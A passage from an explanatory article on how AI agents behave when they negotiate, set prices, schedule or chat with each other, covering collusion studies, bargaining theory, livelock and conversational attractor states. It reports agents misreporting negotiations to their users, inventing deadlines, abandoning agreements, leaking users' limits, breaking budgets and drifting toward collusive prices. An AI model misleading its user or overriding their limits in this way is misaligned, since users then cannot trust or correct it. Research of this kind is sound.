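| DeepSeek Flash | 24% | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| GPT-5 nano | −15% | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |

The GPT sellers earned little because they charged more than even a monopolist would, and customers stayed away. In 14 of the 20 runs, the price drifted to about 3, and in two it fell below cost. Lee found no profit calculation in these agents' plans, only a rule to stay close to the other sellers. This is a milder form of the flaw in the programs that priced the fly book. If every seller bases its price on the others' prices and ignores its own costs, the gain is close to one and nothing pulls the price back to a sensible level.

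The instability spread to other models. Only 11 of the 100 runs that included GPT sellers settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without them. A stable program can therefore end up in an endless exchange because of its partner, which matters for an assistant whose user can't choose which program the other side uses.

Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Gemini and Claude together reached 92% of the extra profit, more than either did alone, while markets with one seller of each model averaged 2%. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers more favorable evidence for variety. In its experiments with DeepSeek-R1, two agents instructed to plan ahead priced 22% above the competitive level. This markup fell to 10% when one agent pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data about its competitor. With five sellers it was 3%, but pairing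 a larger model with a smaller one left it at 21%. The two studies suggest that differences in goals or information weaken tacit collusion more reliably than differences in models.

In all these laboratory markets, the same sellers meet hundreds of times. Two assistants that haggle once over a used bicycle have no future rounds in which to punish each other. The results are more relevant to assistants that sell regularly for their users, and to the customers who buy from them.

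### Why a growth alarm stays silent

The fly book's runaway price could be caught by dividing each price by the one a round earlier and raising an alarm if the ratio stays well above one. Bordeebook's ratio was 1.268 every time. This alarm would miss the harm from a price that is high but stable, because the ratio in a settled market is exactly 1.000, whether the sellers have settled at the competitive price or the monopoly price.

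Watching prices from the start would not help much. In Lee's markets, every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. Prices then fell for a while and settled at a level that was still high. A growth alarm would have recorded a falling price and then a steady one, which looks like healthy competition. Four of the 20 all-Gemini markets settled at 3.00, their opening price.

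A more sensitive alarm would not solve the problem either. Lee's monopoly price is only 54% above the competitive price, and in the market that Fish and colleagues used, the difference is 31%. The fly book's price rose by more than either amount in two rounds. An alarm that went off at increases of 31% or 54% would also go off whenever a seller's costs rose or a product became popular.

A ceiling doesn't prevent this outcome either, because a seller has no reason to forbid a price that earns it more money. Recognizing the problem requires knowing roughly what the price would be under competition, and the exchange between the programs doesn't contain that information. A customer at one of the gas stations that Assad and colleagues studied would have seen only that the station across the street charged about the same. The researchers got the missing information by comparing stations in different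 towns.

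## What makes bargaining and scheduling stop, and do assistants stop?

The two booksellers' programs had no way to end their exchange. A price on a website stays open until somebody buys, so each program could only respond to the other's latest price. When two assistants haggle over a used bicycle, either can end the negotiation by accepting an offer or walking away. In the classic theory of bargaining, people accept offers because they lose something by waiting, but an assistant loses much less than a person does.

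### What waiting costs

Suppose Joel is selling the bicycle and Marta wants to buy it. Each has a walk-away price, the worst price they would accept rather than have no deal. Joel's is $70 and Marta's is $80, so any price in between suits both. The price they agree on determines how they split the $10 difference.

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, worked out how two fully rational people would share such a gain. In his model, one person proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or refuses and makes the next proposal. They can continue for as long as they like, but each refusal multiplies the value of the prize by δ (delta), a number between zero and one. With a δ of 0.9, the $10 is worth $9 after one refusal and $8.10 after two.

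Call the proposer's share *x*. A party that refuses becomes the next proposer and can keep the share *x* of a smaller prize, which is worth δ*x* today. The first proposer therefore has to offer δ*x* and has no reason to offer more. That leaves

*x* = 1 − δ*x*, so *x* = 1/(1 + δ).

The other party gets the rest, δ/(1 + δ). With a δ of 0.9, the proposer keeps about 53%. If Joel's assistant goes first, it asks for $75.26. The rules allow endless bargaining, but Marta's assistant accepts this first offer because refusing would bring her no more than the $4.74 she already gains at that price.

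In this model, a party's share grows with its patience. If the two parties have different discount factors, the first proposer's share is (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂). If δ is 0.9 for Joel and 0.8 for Marta, who needs the bicycle by Monday, Joel gets 71% of the gain when his assistant goes first. Each user therefore has a reason to want the more patient assistant, and software makes it easy for both to be patient.

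Suppose the $10 gain loses 1% of its value per week and a round of bargaining takes 30 seconds. Each refusal then costs about a two-thousandth of a cent, so a thousand refusals would cost about half a cent and take more than eight hours. The model still predicts an immediate deal at about $75, because δ is slightly below one. But that prediction assumes that both sides know each other's limits and care about tiny fractions of a cent. If waiting cost nothing, δ would be exactly one, and neither side would have any reason to accept an offer now rather than later.

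Long bargaining does cost money in tokens. By the same calculation as for the lunch thread, two models exchanging 1,000 short messages read about 25 million tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million, that is $25, or two and a half times the gain from the bicycle. But the users pay this, and an assistant has no reason to consider it when refusing an offer unless its instructions or software include the cost.

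Rubinstein also solved a version in which each round costs each party a fixed sum, which is closer to a token bill. If Joel's assistant costs 1 cent a round and Marta's costs 2 cents, Joel gets the whole $10 when his assistant makes the first offer. When Marta's goes first, she gets only 1 cent. Real assistants seem unlikely to settle on such terms, but the result shows how heavily the theory's predictions depend on the cost of delay.

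A limit on the number of rounds restores the pressure to agree, but it also changes who gets the better deal. If neither side loses anything by waiting and both know that the tenth offer is the last, whoever makes that offer can keep nearly all of the $10, because the other side must accept it or get nothing.

### Rules that force an end

Taking turns doesn't by itself lead to a deal. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) point out that the agents could keep rejecting each other's offers. Another approach is to set rules that make the bargaining end.

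In *Designing Conventions for Automated Negotiation*, Rosenschein and Zlotkin (1994) already expected people's software agents to set up meetings with other people's agents, and asked how they should negotiate. According to Endriss (2006), in *Bilateral Negotiation*, Rosenschein and Zlotkin named one set of rules the "monotonic concession protocol", although the basic ideas go back to the 1950s.

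Under this protocol, both sides make an offer at the same time in every round. They have a deal as soon as either side finds the other's offer at least as good for itself as its own. Until then, each side may repeat its last offer or concede, which means improving the offer for the other side. It may never take a concession back. If both repeat their offers in the same round, the negotiation ends without a deal.

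A negotiation must end if the rules require every round either to finish it or to narrow the gap between the two offers. If Joel opens at $100, Marta opens at $50 and prices come in whole dollars, the gap can shrink at most 50 times. This holds however stubborn or badly designed the two assistants are, provided that something enforces the rules.

The protocol doesn't specify who should concede. Under a companion method, the Zeuthen strategy, the side with more to lose from a breakdown concedes. Say Joel asks for $78 and Marta offers $74. Joel would gain $8 at his own price and $4 at hers, so he would lose half of his gain by accepting her offer. Marta would gain $6 at her price and $2 at his, so she would lose two-thirds of hers by accepting his. Joel would give up the smaller share, so he concedes. If both sides follow this method, they settle near $75, where the product of their gains is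 largest. But each side needs to know the other's limit to do the calculation, and hagglers normally keep their limits secret.

### Two offers that never meet

A simpler method doesn't require such knowledge. Suppose each assistant halves the distance between its current offer and its own user's walk-away price in every round. The table shows two versions of the bicycle sale. The most Marta will pay is $80 in both, and the lowest price Joel will accept is $70 in the first and $85 in the second.

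| Round | Joel asks (limit $70) | Joel asks (limit $85) | Marta offers (limit $80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | $100.00 | $100.00 | $50.00 |
| 1 | $85.00 | $92.50 | $65.00 |
| 2 | $77.50 | $88.75 | $72.50 |
| 3 | $73.75 | $86.88 | $76.25 |
| 4 | deal reached | $85.94 | $78.13 |
| 10 | deal reached | $85.01 | $79.97 |

If the limits are $70 and $80, Marta offers more than Joel asks in the third round, and the assistants can split the difference at $75.

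With limits of $85 and $80, no price suits both users. After *n* rounds the gap is 5 + 45/2^*n* dollars, which approaches $5 but never reaches it. Each assistant concedes in every round, so the protocol's rule about repeated offers never applies, and each assistant can tell its user that the talks are progressing.

A minimum concession closes this loophole. If every concession must be at least $1, Joel's assistant can't concede in the fourth round, because its next step would be only 94 cents. Marta's assistant makes one more concession, of $1.88, and then can't concede either. Neither moves in the fifth round, so the negotiation ends.

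The same minimum can also prevent a good deal. If Joel's limit were $79.50, he and Marta could both accept any price from there to $80. But under the halving method, his assistant would still be asking for $80.78 and Marta's offering $78.13 when the steps became too small to continue. Letting each side name its actual limit as a final offer before giving up would fix this.

An attentive assistant might leave earlier. Marta's offers of $50, $65 and $72.50 rise by $15 and then by half that, $7.50. Joel's assistant could guess that they are approaching $80 and walk away after the second round. This works only if Marta's assistant keeps halving its increases.

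Both sides could also state their limits at the start and find out immediately whether a deal is possible. But when one is possible, a side that reveals its limit can end up with a worse deal. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested this with a scripted opponent that offers exactly the other side's limit once it learns it. A carefully programmed agent normally captured 70% of the best achievable gain in these tests, but it got none when Liu added a single sentence revealing its limit. Liu made the opponent harsher than today's language models, which often fail to exploit such information. Still, the 17 models tested gave away their users' limits in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model.

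### Stepping aside at the same moment

Scheduling can fail even when nobody's interests conflict. Suppose Marta and Joel are both free on Thursday and Friday and don't mind which day they meet. Each assistant puts a tentative hold on one day and tells the other. To be accommodating, each is also set to release its hold and switch to the other's day if the two have chosen differently.

Marta's assistant holds Thursday and Joel's holds Friday. Their messages cross, so Marta's switches to Friday while Joel's switches to Thursday. The new messages cross as well, and both switch back. If timers start both assistants at the same moment every half hour, they switch 48 times a day.

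Computer scientists use the term livelock for a state in which all parties keep acting but none makes progress. Livelocked parties look busy, unlike deadlocked ones, which do nothing because each is waiting for the other. Two people who keep stepping aside for each other in a corridor usually escape in seconds because their movements never match perfectly, but two copies of the same program may match perfectly and stay stuck.

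Chance can break the pattern. If each assistant tosses a coin to decide whether to switch, they end up on the same day whenever exactly one of them switches. That happens half the time, so they need two rounds on average. The chance that they are still on different days after ten rounds is one in 1,024.

A random delay achieves the same result faster. Suppose each assistant waits for a random time of up to ten minutes, checks its messages again and only then switches. The assistant whose wait ends first switches, and the other finds that the days now match. The method fails only if the second wait ends before the first assistant's message arrives. If messages take five seconds to arrive, this happens in about 1.7% of attempts, and the assistants can try again.

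A fixed order of priority works too. The assistants might agree that the user whose name comes first in the alphabet keeps the day, so Joel's assistant stays put and Marta's switches. This takes one round and uses no randomness, which makes it attractive for larger groups. But it relies on both assistants following the rule. If Joel's always switches instead, Marta's will follow the rule and keep switching too. The coin is safer with an unknown partner because it works even if only one side uses it.

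Strict turn-taking prevents this kind of livelock because each assistant waits for a reply before acting, so their messages can't cross. That is why the lunch thread was safe. The risk returns when assistants act on timers or edit a shared calendar directly.

### Agreements that come undone

In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had two agents buy resources such as wood and stone from a shared supply, rather than coordinate calendars. Each agent had private projects that needed particular mixtures of resources, and could send the other up to five messages before both submitted their orders at the same time. If the two orders together exceeded the supply, neither agent earned anything.

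The researchers ran 720 games of four rounds each, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash in every pairing. They used only problems that each model could solve alone when given all the information, so failures in the game came from the interaction rather than a lack of reasoning ability.

The agents' orders exceeded the supply in 15.7% of rounds. The rate was 24.7% where their goals conflicted most and 6.9% where their goals were fully compatible. In games between two copies of the same model with conflicting goals, 78% of rounds failed when the agents couldn't talk and about 31% when they could. Agents usually recovered, earning points in 83% of the rounds after such a failure. This is encouraging for scheduling, where a collision matters less if the agents can fix it in the next round.

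Agents often didn't keep to their agreements. Yao and colleagues used a language model to label the conversations, and it found abandoned agreements in about 42% of the rounds that exceeded the supply. In some cases, an agent proposed a split, its partner accepted, and the first agent then ordered something else. Letting both agents see each other's projects made almost no difference. If Marta's assistant agrees to Friday and then books Thursday, the lunch has to be arranged again. An assistant that stops talking may not have finished the task, so the software should check that both calendars show the same day.

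GPT-5 mini and Qwen often decided before using all five messages, while Sonnet 4.5 more often used all five. The researchers suggest that longer discussion helped Sonnet cope with new partners. But when Sonnet used all five messages, the limit ended the conversation, so the experiment can't show how long it would have continued.

### Haggling when no deal exists

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies negotiations that closely resemble the bicycle sale with limits of $85 and $80. Nine models bargained over the prices of real electronic devices, vehicles and homes. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over 50 products and five budgets, for a total of 20,250 negotiations.

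The seller knew the wholesale cost and had orders not to sell below it. The buyer knew the retail price and had orders not to exceed its budget. The lowest budget was 80% of the wholesale cost, or about $17,277 for a Toyota Camry with an estimated wholesale cost of $21,596. No deal was permissible at that budget, so the right move was to say so and end the negotiation.

Many buyers kept asking for reductions after the seller had clearly stated its lowest price, and some continued until the researchers' limit of 30 rounds. Zhu and colleagues call this a negotiation deadlock, although in the terms used above it is a livelock, because both agents keep writing. It was most common among weaker models buying on low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B. The instructions told the buyer to reject a deal it couldn't afford, so it was allowed to walk away, but nothing forced it to.

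The set-up probably made these deadlocks more common. After each round, another model judged whether the buyer had accepted, rejected or wanted to continue, and the talks could end early only if the buyer accepted or rejected. A seller that had named its final price still had to answer the next request. In a real sale, Joel's assistant could end the conversation itself.

From the fifth turn on, Liu's scripted opponent leaves if the agent makes two proposals in a row that are far beyond anything the opponent could accept. When Liu tested a simple program that never conceded, the opponent walked out in 97% of cases. This stopping rule responds to a lack of progress, so it can end a hopeless negotiation early without cutting off a productive one. It also works when only one side uses it.

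Stopping sooner isn't always better. Zhu and colleagues found three other kinds of failure, all of which involve reaching a deal too easily:

- Some agents broke their users' limits. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded the buyer's budget in 11.8% of negotiations, against 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini. As a seller, Qwen2.5-7B also went below cost in 7.9%.
- Some buyers with generous budgets paid more than the retail price, often after telling the seller how much they had.
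- Buyers with more money tended to accept the first price within their budget, and their average discounts were up to nine percentage points smaller.

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) gives the example of an agent that was supposed to spend $500 on an iPhone but agreed to $900. Simply pushing assistants to close deals faster would risk more of these mistakes.

All nine models date from early 2025 or earlier. The better negotiators among them had fewer of these problems overall. This suggests that newer models would do better, but doesn't show that the problem has gone away.

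### Longer haggling with a user present

In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that a user's involvement lengthened exchanges, even though a person can say when to stop. They ran 11,200 negotiations with eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, in seven games that ranged from selling a bicycle to sharing out camping supplies.

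In half of the runs, both agents had only written instructions. In the other half, one agent could also consult a user, played by another language model, and needed that user's consent to a deal. Agents with a user made an average of 5.0 offers, compared with 2.9 for agents without one. They also conceded in smaller steps and earned 13.7% more. Five offers is hardly a runaway exchange, but the result means that adding a person doesn't by itself shorten the bargaining.

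The user's control also depended on what the agent reported. In about 13% of runs with a user, the agent gave the user false information about the negotiation or left out an important alternative. One agent promised to counter at $42, accepted $43 without doing so, and then told its user that the other side had held firm. Another said it would finalize a deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no such time limit. Users can therefore judge whether the talks are still making progress better from the messages than from the agent's summary. But in a smaller test, letting the simulated users see the negotiation did not make the agents behave better toward them.

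The transcripts also contain a good example of how an agent bargains when it loses little by waiting. Two agents had to divide $100, and both users would get nothing if they failed to agree within 40 turns. After nine turns, one agent was offering $10 and the other was demanding $75. The second agent lowered its demand to $65 and warned that small steps would leave both with nothing, but in its private notes it wrote, "No need to accept low offers now; deadline is far." Two turns later the offers were still $40 apart. This is only one negotiation, but the agent's reasoning fits the theory well, because refusing an offer carries little risk when the deadline is distant.

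In another transcript, an agent complained that its counterpart had backed out of tentative agreements at $40 and $41 and was now asking for $43. If that account was right, the counterpart did what the monotonic concession protocol forbids. When either side can take back concessions, the gap between their offers is not guaranteed to keep shrinking.

### What a turn limit hides

All four experiments limited how long the agents could negotiate. Zhu and colleagues stopped each negotiation after 30 rounds, and Liu after ten turns. Yao and colleagues allowed each agent five messages before a decision. They acknowledge that real negotiations are more open-ended. The transcripts from Pan and colleagues show a limit of 40 turns.

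These limits are sensible because researchers have to pay for tokens, but they make it impossible to distinguish an exchange that would have ended one message later from one that would never have ended. Suppose 99 out of 100 negotiations finish after five rounds and the other would go on forever. With a limit of 30 rounds, the average length is 5.25 rounds, and the runaway exchange appears in the results as one failed deal.

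Researchers could separate the two cases by letting negotiations continue past the limit. If most negotiations that reach 30 rounds end by round 60, the agents are merely slow. If nearly all are still running at round 120, only the limit was stopping them. None of the four studies reports such a test, so their results are better evidence of how well agents bargain than of whether they would stop without a limit.

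The distinction matters because personal assistants may not have an equivalent limit. OpenClaw's timeouts, for instance, cover single runs and not a whole exchange.

### Project Deal

The best evidence that delegated bargaining can finish comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which AI agents traded people's real belongings. In December 2025, Claude briefly interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee then got an agent with a $100 budget, and the agents traded in a Slack channel for a week, unable to ask their users for advice or approval.

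The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. They had no prescribed procedure and had to find partners, make offers and recognize an agreement in ordinary language. Afterwards the employees met and exchanged the goods. On average, they rated the deals close to fair, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

In one of the deals, for a folding bicycle, the seller's agent asked for $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, the seller's agent suggested $65, and the buyer's agent accepted. This is very close to the theoretical recommendation, because each side moved toward the other, neither withdrew a concession, and they settled on the midpoint after three offers.

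By contrast, two agents had what Anthropic calls a surprisingly protracted discussion about letting one employee spend a day with another's dog. One agent invented personal details, including a move to a new home, which is an example of the drift described earlier. The agents still eventually agreed on a date, and the outing took place.

Anthropic ran the market in four versions at once, two with Claude Opus 4.5 alone and two in which about half of the users had the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents closed 782 deals across the four versions, though only one version led to real exchanges. Users lost money when the weaker model represented them. For example, the same bicycle sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. But the markets that included Haiku still produced deals, so bargaining badly did not prevent agents from finishing.

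Anthropic's account mentions no limit on the number of messages, which makes the result stronger evidence than a success under a cap. However, other features of the market limited loops. The software gave each agent a turn in random order, so a message did not immediately trigger a reply, and two agents that kept answering each other could not have sped up or crowded out the rest. Each item could be sold only once, each agent had limited money, and an agent that could not reach a deal with one seller could turn to dozens of others. Two personal assistants that answer each other's emails directly have none of these safeguards by default.

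The results also count only deals, so they can't show how many negotiations failed or how long those lasted. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and all the agents were Claude models in a market that Anthropic deliberately did not make very competitive. Under those conditions, though, the agents regularly finished negotiations without anyone stepping in. They also had a definite task to complete, unlike models that talk without one, which can settle into repetitive patterns known as attractors.

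## What happens when language models are left talking to each other?

An attractor is a pattern that conversations between models settle into from many different starting points. Researchers look for one by connecting two models, giving them an opening line but no task, and letting them talk for a fixed number of turns. The conversations usually start out varied and later narrow, often to compliments, farewells or one repeated phrase.

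### No way to say nothing

The software behind such a conversation sends the first model the text so far. The model writes a message and ends it with a marker that means "finished", and the software passes the message to the second model, which does the same. The marker ends only the message, and neither model can write anything that ends the conversation. A person with nothing to add can stop replying, but a model in this set-up has to produce something whenever the software calls it.

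Even an empty message counts as a reply. In *models have some pretty funny attractor states* (aryaj, Nanda and Rajamanoharan, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 talked about self-awareness, said goodbye and then sent each other several blank messages, which the software delivered like any others. Eventually one copy remarked that exchanging silence was "just the recursive loop in its final form", the other agreed, and they said goodbye again.

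Training probably makes this worse. Companies train chat models mostly on conversations in which a person wants an answer, so the models get little practice with messages that don't need one.

A personal assistant can stay silent if its software allows it, as OpenClaw's heartbeat does. But the model has to use that option, and an instruction to answer every message, like the one Marta and Joel gave, tells it not to.

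### How a slight habit grows

The best-known attractor appeared in Claude Opus 4, released by Anthropic in May 2025. Anthropic's system card, the report that accompanied the model, covers 200 conversations of 30 turns between two copies. In 90 to 100 percent of them, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence, according to a passage quoted in Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out*. Many of these conversations then moved on to lavish gratitude, then to spiritual themes, and finally to emoji or near silence. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic named the pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had not trained the model to do this.

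Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025) suggests that Claude may have a bias toward spiritual talk that is too slight to notice in an answer about flatworm genetics but accumulates when each message builds on the one before. Image models do something similar when asked to copy a picture and then copy the copy, hundreds of times. Each copy is nearly right, but the small errors go in the same direction and add up to a grotesque caricature. The essay presents this explanation as a theory, and nobody has traced the process inside the model.

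Some invented numbers show how it could work. Give each message a score for warmth, and say that a model's reply has 90% of the warmth of the message it answers, plus one point of its own. A person who writes only neutral messages, with a score of zero, gets replies that score one and never sees anything odd. When two copies talk to each other, the scores run 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, because each side returns a slightly warmer version of what it received. After *n* messages the score is

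10 × (1 − 0.9^*n*),

which is 6.5 after ten messages and 9.6 after thirty. The limit is 10. A conversation that started at 20 would cool down to 10 as well, which is what makes it an attractor. The arithmetic is the same as for the bookseller with the fixed $5 markup.

### Twenty debates

If each model has its own slight habits, each should have its own attractor, and a mixed pair should end up somewhere between the two. Ko and Geiping (2026) tested this in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* with debates on 20 topics, including school uniforms, zoos and the four-day workweek. One agent supported the proposal and the other opposed it for 20 turns, with no winner and no decision to reach. The two agents were either the same model ("self-play") or different models ("mixed-play").

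To compare the debates, Ko and Geiping turned each message into a list of 384 numbers, using a program that gives similar texts similar numbers. They then subtracted the average for the topic, so that a message about zoos would not stand out just because it mentioned animals. They treated the last message of each debate as its endpoint.

Ko and Geiping's main measure of whether models have separate attractors is a "basin separation score". The score is the average squared distance between a model's self-play endpoints and those of the nearest other model, divided by the spread of the model's own endpoints. They treat any score above one as separation. The eight models scored between 1.50 (Nemotron) and 4.08 (Gemini Flash).

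That reading is too generous, because the score can't fall below one. The average squared distance between two groups equals the squared distance between their centers plus the spread of each group. Dividing by a model's own spread therefore always adds one to its score. Two models with equal spreads and completely overlapping endpoints would score two. Gemini Flash's 4.08 consists of 1 from its own spread, about 2 from the larger spread of its neighbor GPT-4o mini, and only about 1.1 from the distance between their centers.

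Other checks give stronger evidence for the attractors. When Ko and Geiping repeated some of the self-play debates with different random choices, the endpoints were in similar regions. Models also drifted apart from each other when they had neutral roles instead of opposing ones. Endpoints clustered by model rather than by topic, but only weakly, scoring 0.066 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For five of the eight models, messages on different topics were farther apart at the end of the debates than at the start. So these attractors are recognizable ways of speaking, and most are far from a single fixed text.

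### Who pulls whom

In the mixed debates, Ko and Geiping measured how far each model moved toward its partner. Let *s* be the model's endpoint when it debates itself, *p* the partner's endpoint when the partner debates itself, and *m* the model's endpoint in the mixed debate. The pull is

α = (*m* − *s*) · (*p* − *s*) / |*p* − *s*|².

The score is zero if the model has not moved toward its partner and one if it has moved all the way. The table shows each model's average score and how that model tended to talk in self-play.

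| Model | Pull toward partner | Habit in self-play |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.67 | Paraphrases one template |
| Nemotron | 0.59 | Repeats slogans word for word |
| Gemini Flash | 0.54 | Declares agreement |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.52 | Keeps arguing |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.44 | Expresses appreciation |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.36 | Concedes a point, then rebuts it |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | Comments on the conversation |

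Claude Haiku moved least toward its partners and had the strongest pull on them. Nemotron, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash each moved further toward Claude Haiku than it moved toward them, by about half the distance between the two models. Qwen was the only partner for which this difference was too small to distinguish from zero. GPT-4.1 nano's place at the top is less certain because its only partner was GPT-4o mini. On average, the two endpoints of a mixed pair were 24% closer together than the endpoints the same models reached in self-play, but Grok and Gemini Flash ended up no closer.

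A debate between Haiku and Gemini Flash Lite about cell phones in schools clearly shows Haiku's influence. Haiku remarked that the two had stopped debating and might only be reinforcing a consensus. Gemini praised the insight and began making similar remarks, but the two continued to agree in increasingly abstract terms.

The debate about school uniforms between GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite most resembled the lunch that never finishes. Gemini opened by mildly praising a thoughtful counterpoint. GPT-4o mini returned the compliment, Gemini welcomed their common ground, and GPT-4o mini thanked it for the kind words. By the later turns, the two were exchanging near-identical tributes to each other's dedication and hardly mentioned uniforms.

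This was an extreme case of a general trend. Ko and Geiping had another model score the messages, and the average agreement score, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.28 in the first turns to 0.69 in the last. The share of purely social content grew from under 2% to 51% in GPT-4o mini's messages and from under 3% to 43% in Gemini Flash Lite's, but only to 11% in Grok's.

The theory of growing habits doesn't fully explain the results, because opinions did not become steadily more extreme. When agents had no assigned side, each model settled at its own level of support. When they did, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen agents tended to drift toward neutral, while Grok kept its position.

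### Repetition without manners

Models that were never trained to be polite get stuck too. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) connected the "base" versions of Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B, which have learned to continue text but not to act as assistants. Without any instructions, each model continued the other's latest output for 25 turns apiece.

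Of 50 such exchanges, 35 became repetitive. One began with a sentence about train stations at night, moved on to coffee shops, and ended as a list of local places the writer liked to go: the grocery store, the pharmacy, the post office, the library. The opening sentences came from novels, news, encyclopedia entries, scientific papers and another language model, and repetition was common with every source.

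A base model predicts what comes next in a text, and when the same phrase has just appeared three times, the most likely continuation is a fourth. Once one model produced a repetitive phrase, the other copied it, which made both more likely to keep repeating it.

The set-up made it easier for the models to get stuck. Maiti and colleagues limited every output to 50 tokens, which often cut it off mid-sentence, and a model that reads only 50 tokens may see nothing but the repeated phrase. They acknowledge that longer outputs might change the result. An assistant normally rereads the whole thread, including the messages from before the loop began. The 70% is therefore a poor estimate of how often assistants would get stuck, but the experiment does show that loops can occur without courtesy.

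### How hard it is to get out

One interruption might be enough to free a pair of models from a pattern. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) measured how long the interruption would have to be. In the main experiments, GPT-4o mini continued its own text for 30 steps. Partway through, the software inserted a passage of 5 to 400 tokens, and Kaplanski checked whether the run ended in a different cluster of similar texts than a matching run with no insertion.

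A passage of about 40 tokens, or two sentences, changed the ending in half of the runs, but two undisturbed runs with the same beginning also ended differently 35% of the time. The largest effect beyond this chance level was 32 percentage points, at 400 tokens. Only passages that fitted the text had a clear effect, while unrelated neutral ones had almost none. A dialogue between a simulated user and a helpful agent was easier to disturb. Its ending differed in 62% of runs after five neutral tokens, although this figure includes differences due to chance.

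Many of the changes did not last. When the software kept only the most recent 12,000 characters, a 400-token passage permanently pushed the text out of its original group in 36% of runs, partly because the software soon dropped the passage from the model's input. When the software kept the full history, a 400-token passage succeeded about half the time and a 1,500-token passage 75% to 80% of the time. Repetitive text worked less well than varied text of the same length.

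These experiments used small models from a single company, and they tested changes of content rather than requests to stop, which a model might obey at once. Still, they suggest a problem for assistants that shorten old threads to save tokens. If Marta interrupts the thank-yous with a remark about something else, her assistant may follow her for a few messages, then go back to thanking Joel once the software trims her remark from the thread.

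### With a job, or with an exit

Most of these conversations had no task, no penalty for continuing and no way to leave. They show what models tend to do under those conditions, but not how often two assistants would do the same while rescheduling a dentist's appointment.

Giving the models a task makes spiritual bliss less likely but doesn't prevent it. Anthropic also ran automated safety tests in which Claude Opus 4 had a specific task or role, and about 13% of the conversations still reached spiritual bliss within 50 turns. In one test, where an auditing program was trying to provoke dangerous behavior, the conversation began with plans for a secret criminal network and ended with lines about a gateless gate. The 13% figure can't be used as a rate for personal assistants either, because none of these tests involved an errand and few errands take 50 turns.

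The closest workplace example is Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in which a Claude agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. In the second phase, Anthropic added a manager agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets for Claudius. Claudius had to report to Cash in a Slack channel reserved for the two of them.

Anthropic's staff sometimes woke up to find that the agents had been chatting all night and had moved on to "eternal transcendence". In one message, Cash celebrated 12 hours and 47 minutes of progress, from nothing to $527 and an "infinite pipeline" on four continents. Claudius called this the pinnacle of achievement and sent an "ultimate final confirmation" with a list of completion metrics. The agents were still using business terms but were no longer discussing actual business. A sale like those in Project Deal ends when the two sides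 agree, whereas a duty to report to the boss has no set end.

The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic doesn't say which model was in use on those nights, how many nights there were, or what they cost. Both agents always ran on the same model, which Anthropic blames for their shared blind spots and which would also have given them the same habits to amplify. Because Anthropic controlled both agents, it was eventually able to deal with the problem through what it calls "more aggressive prompting".

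Letting models end a conversation seems to help more than giving them a task. When Anthropic let copies of Opus 4 end their conversations at any time, they stopped after about seven turns on average. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other profusely, according to the passage in Nautilus, but they typically stopped before the bliss, the emoji and the silence. This is good evidence that the conversations had gone on so long largely because of the set-up. A few conversations could still have been very long, since seven turns is only an average, and the result covers only one model talking to itself.

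### Newer models

By 2026, newer Claude models no longer ended their conversations in bliss, but they still had trouble ending them. Anthropic repeated its test with seven Claude models for the April 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of that part of the card, gives the results for 200 conversations per model. Opus 4.1 ended in bliss in 32% of its conversations, but bliss never appeared in models from version 4.5 on. Instead, 57% of Opus 4.6's conversations and 66% of Sonnet 4.6's shrank to single emoji. Mythos Preview stayed coherent, but in 55% of its conversations the two copies ended up repeatedly discussing their inability to conclude.

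Other companies' models behave differently. In 30-turn conversations from five open-ended prompts, aryaj and colleagues found that copies of GPT-5.2 tended to draw up frameworks and kept refining them. When the opening line was about climbing, the copies began with sensible advice, moved on to a script for settling arguments about climbing grades, and ended by sending each other the sentence "Grades are local."

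Forbidding the habit worked only for a while. Aryaj and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 nine rules against frameworks, numbered versions, decision trees and the like. The conversation started normally, but by turn 22 the copies had built a new branching decision system. The rules worked better when the copies also had a definite topic. In three runs on climbing, they stayed on the subject, though in rather technical detail. That is encouraging for assistants, which usually have a topic, but three runs are very few.

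Pairing different models did not prevent these loops. A Claude Sonnet model and Grok invented a color called "synchroil" and wrote a covenant in its honor. Sonnet then pointed out that they were only repeating their own output and suggested stopping. Grok agreed, but the two kept going, exchanging identical rows of symbols.

Training clearly affects how these conversations go. The same researchers tested OLMo, an open model whose developers also publish versions from partway through training. One of these versions got stuck in word-for-word repetition in every conversation, while later versions produced tutorials and fantasy stories. A developer could therefore presumably train a model to end conversations well.

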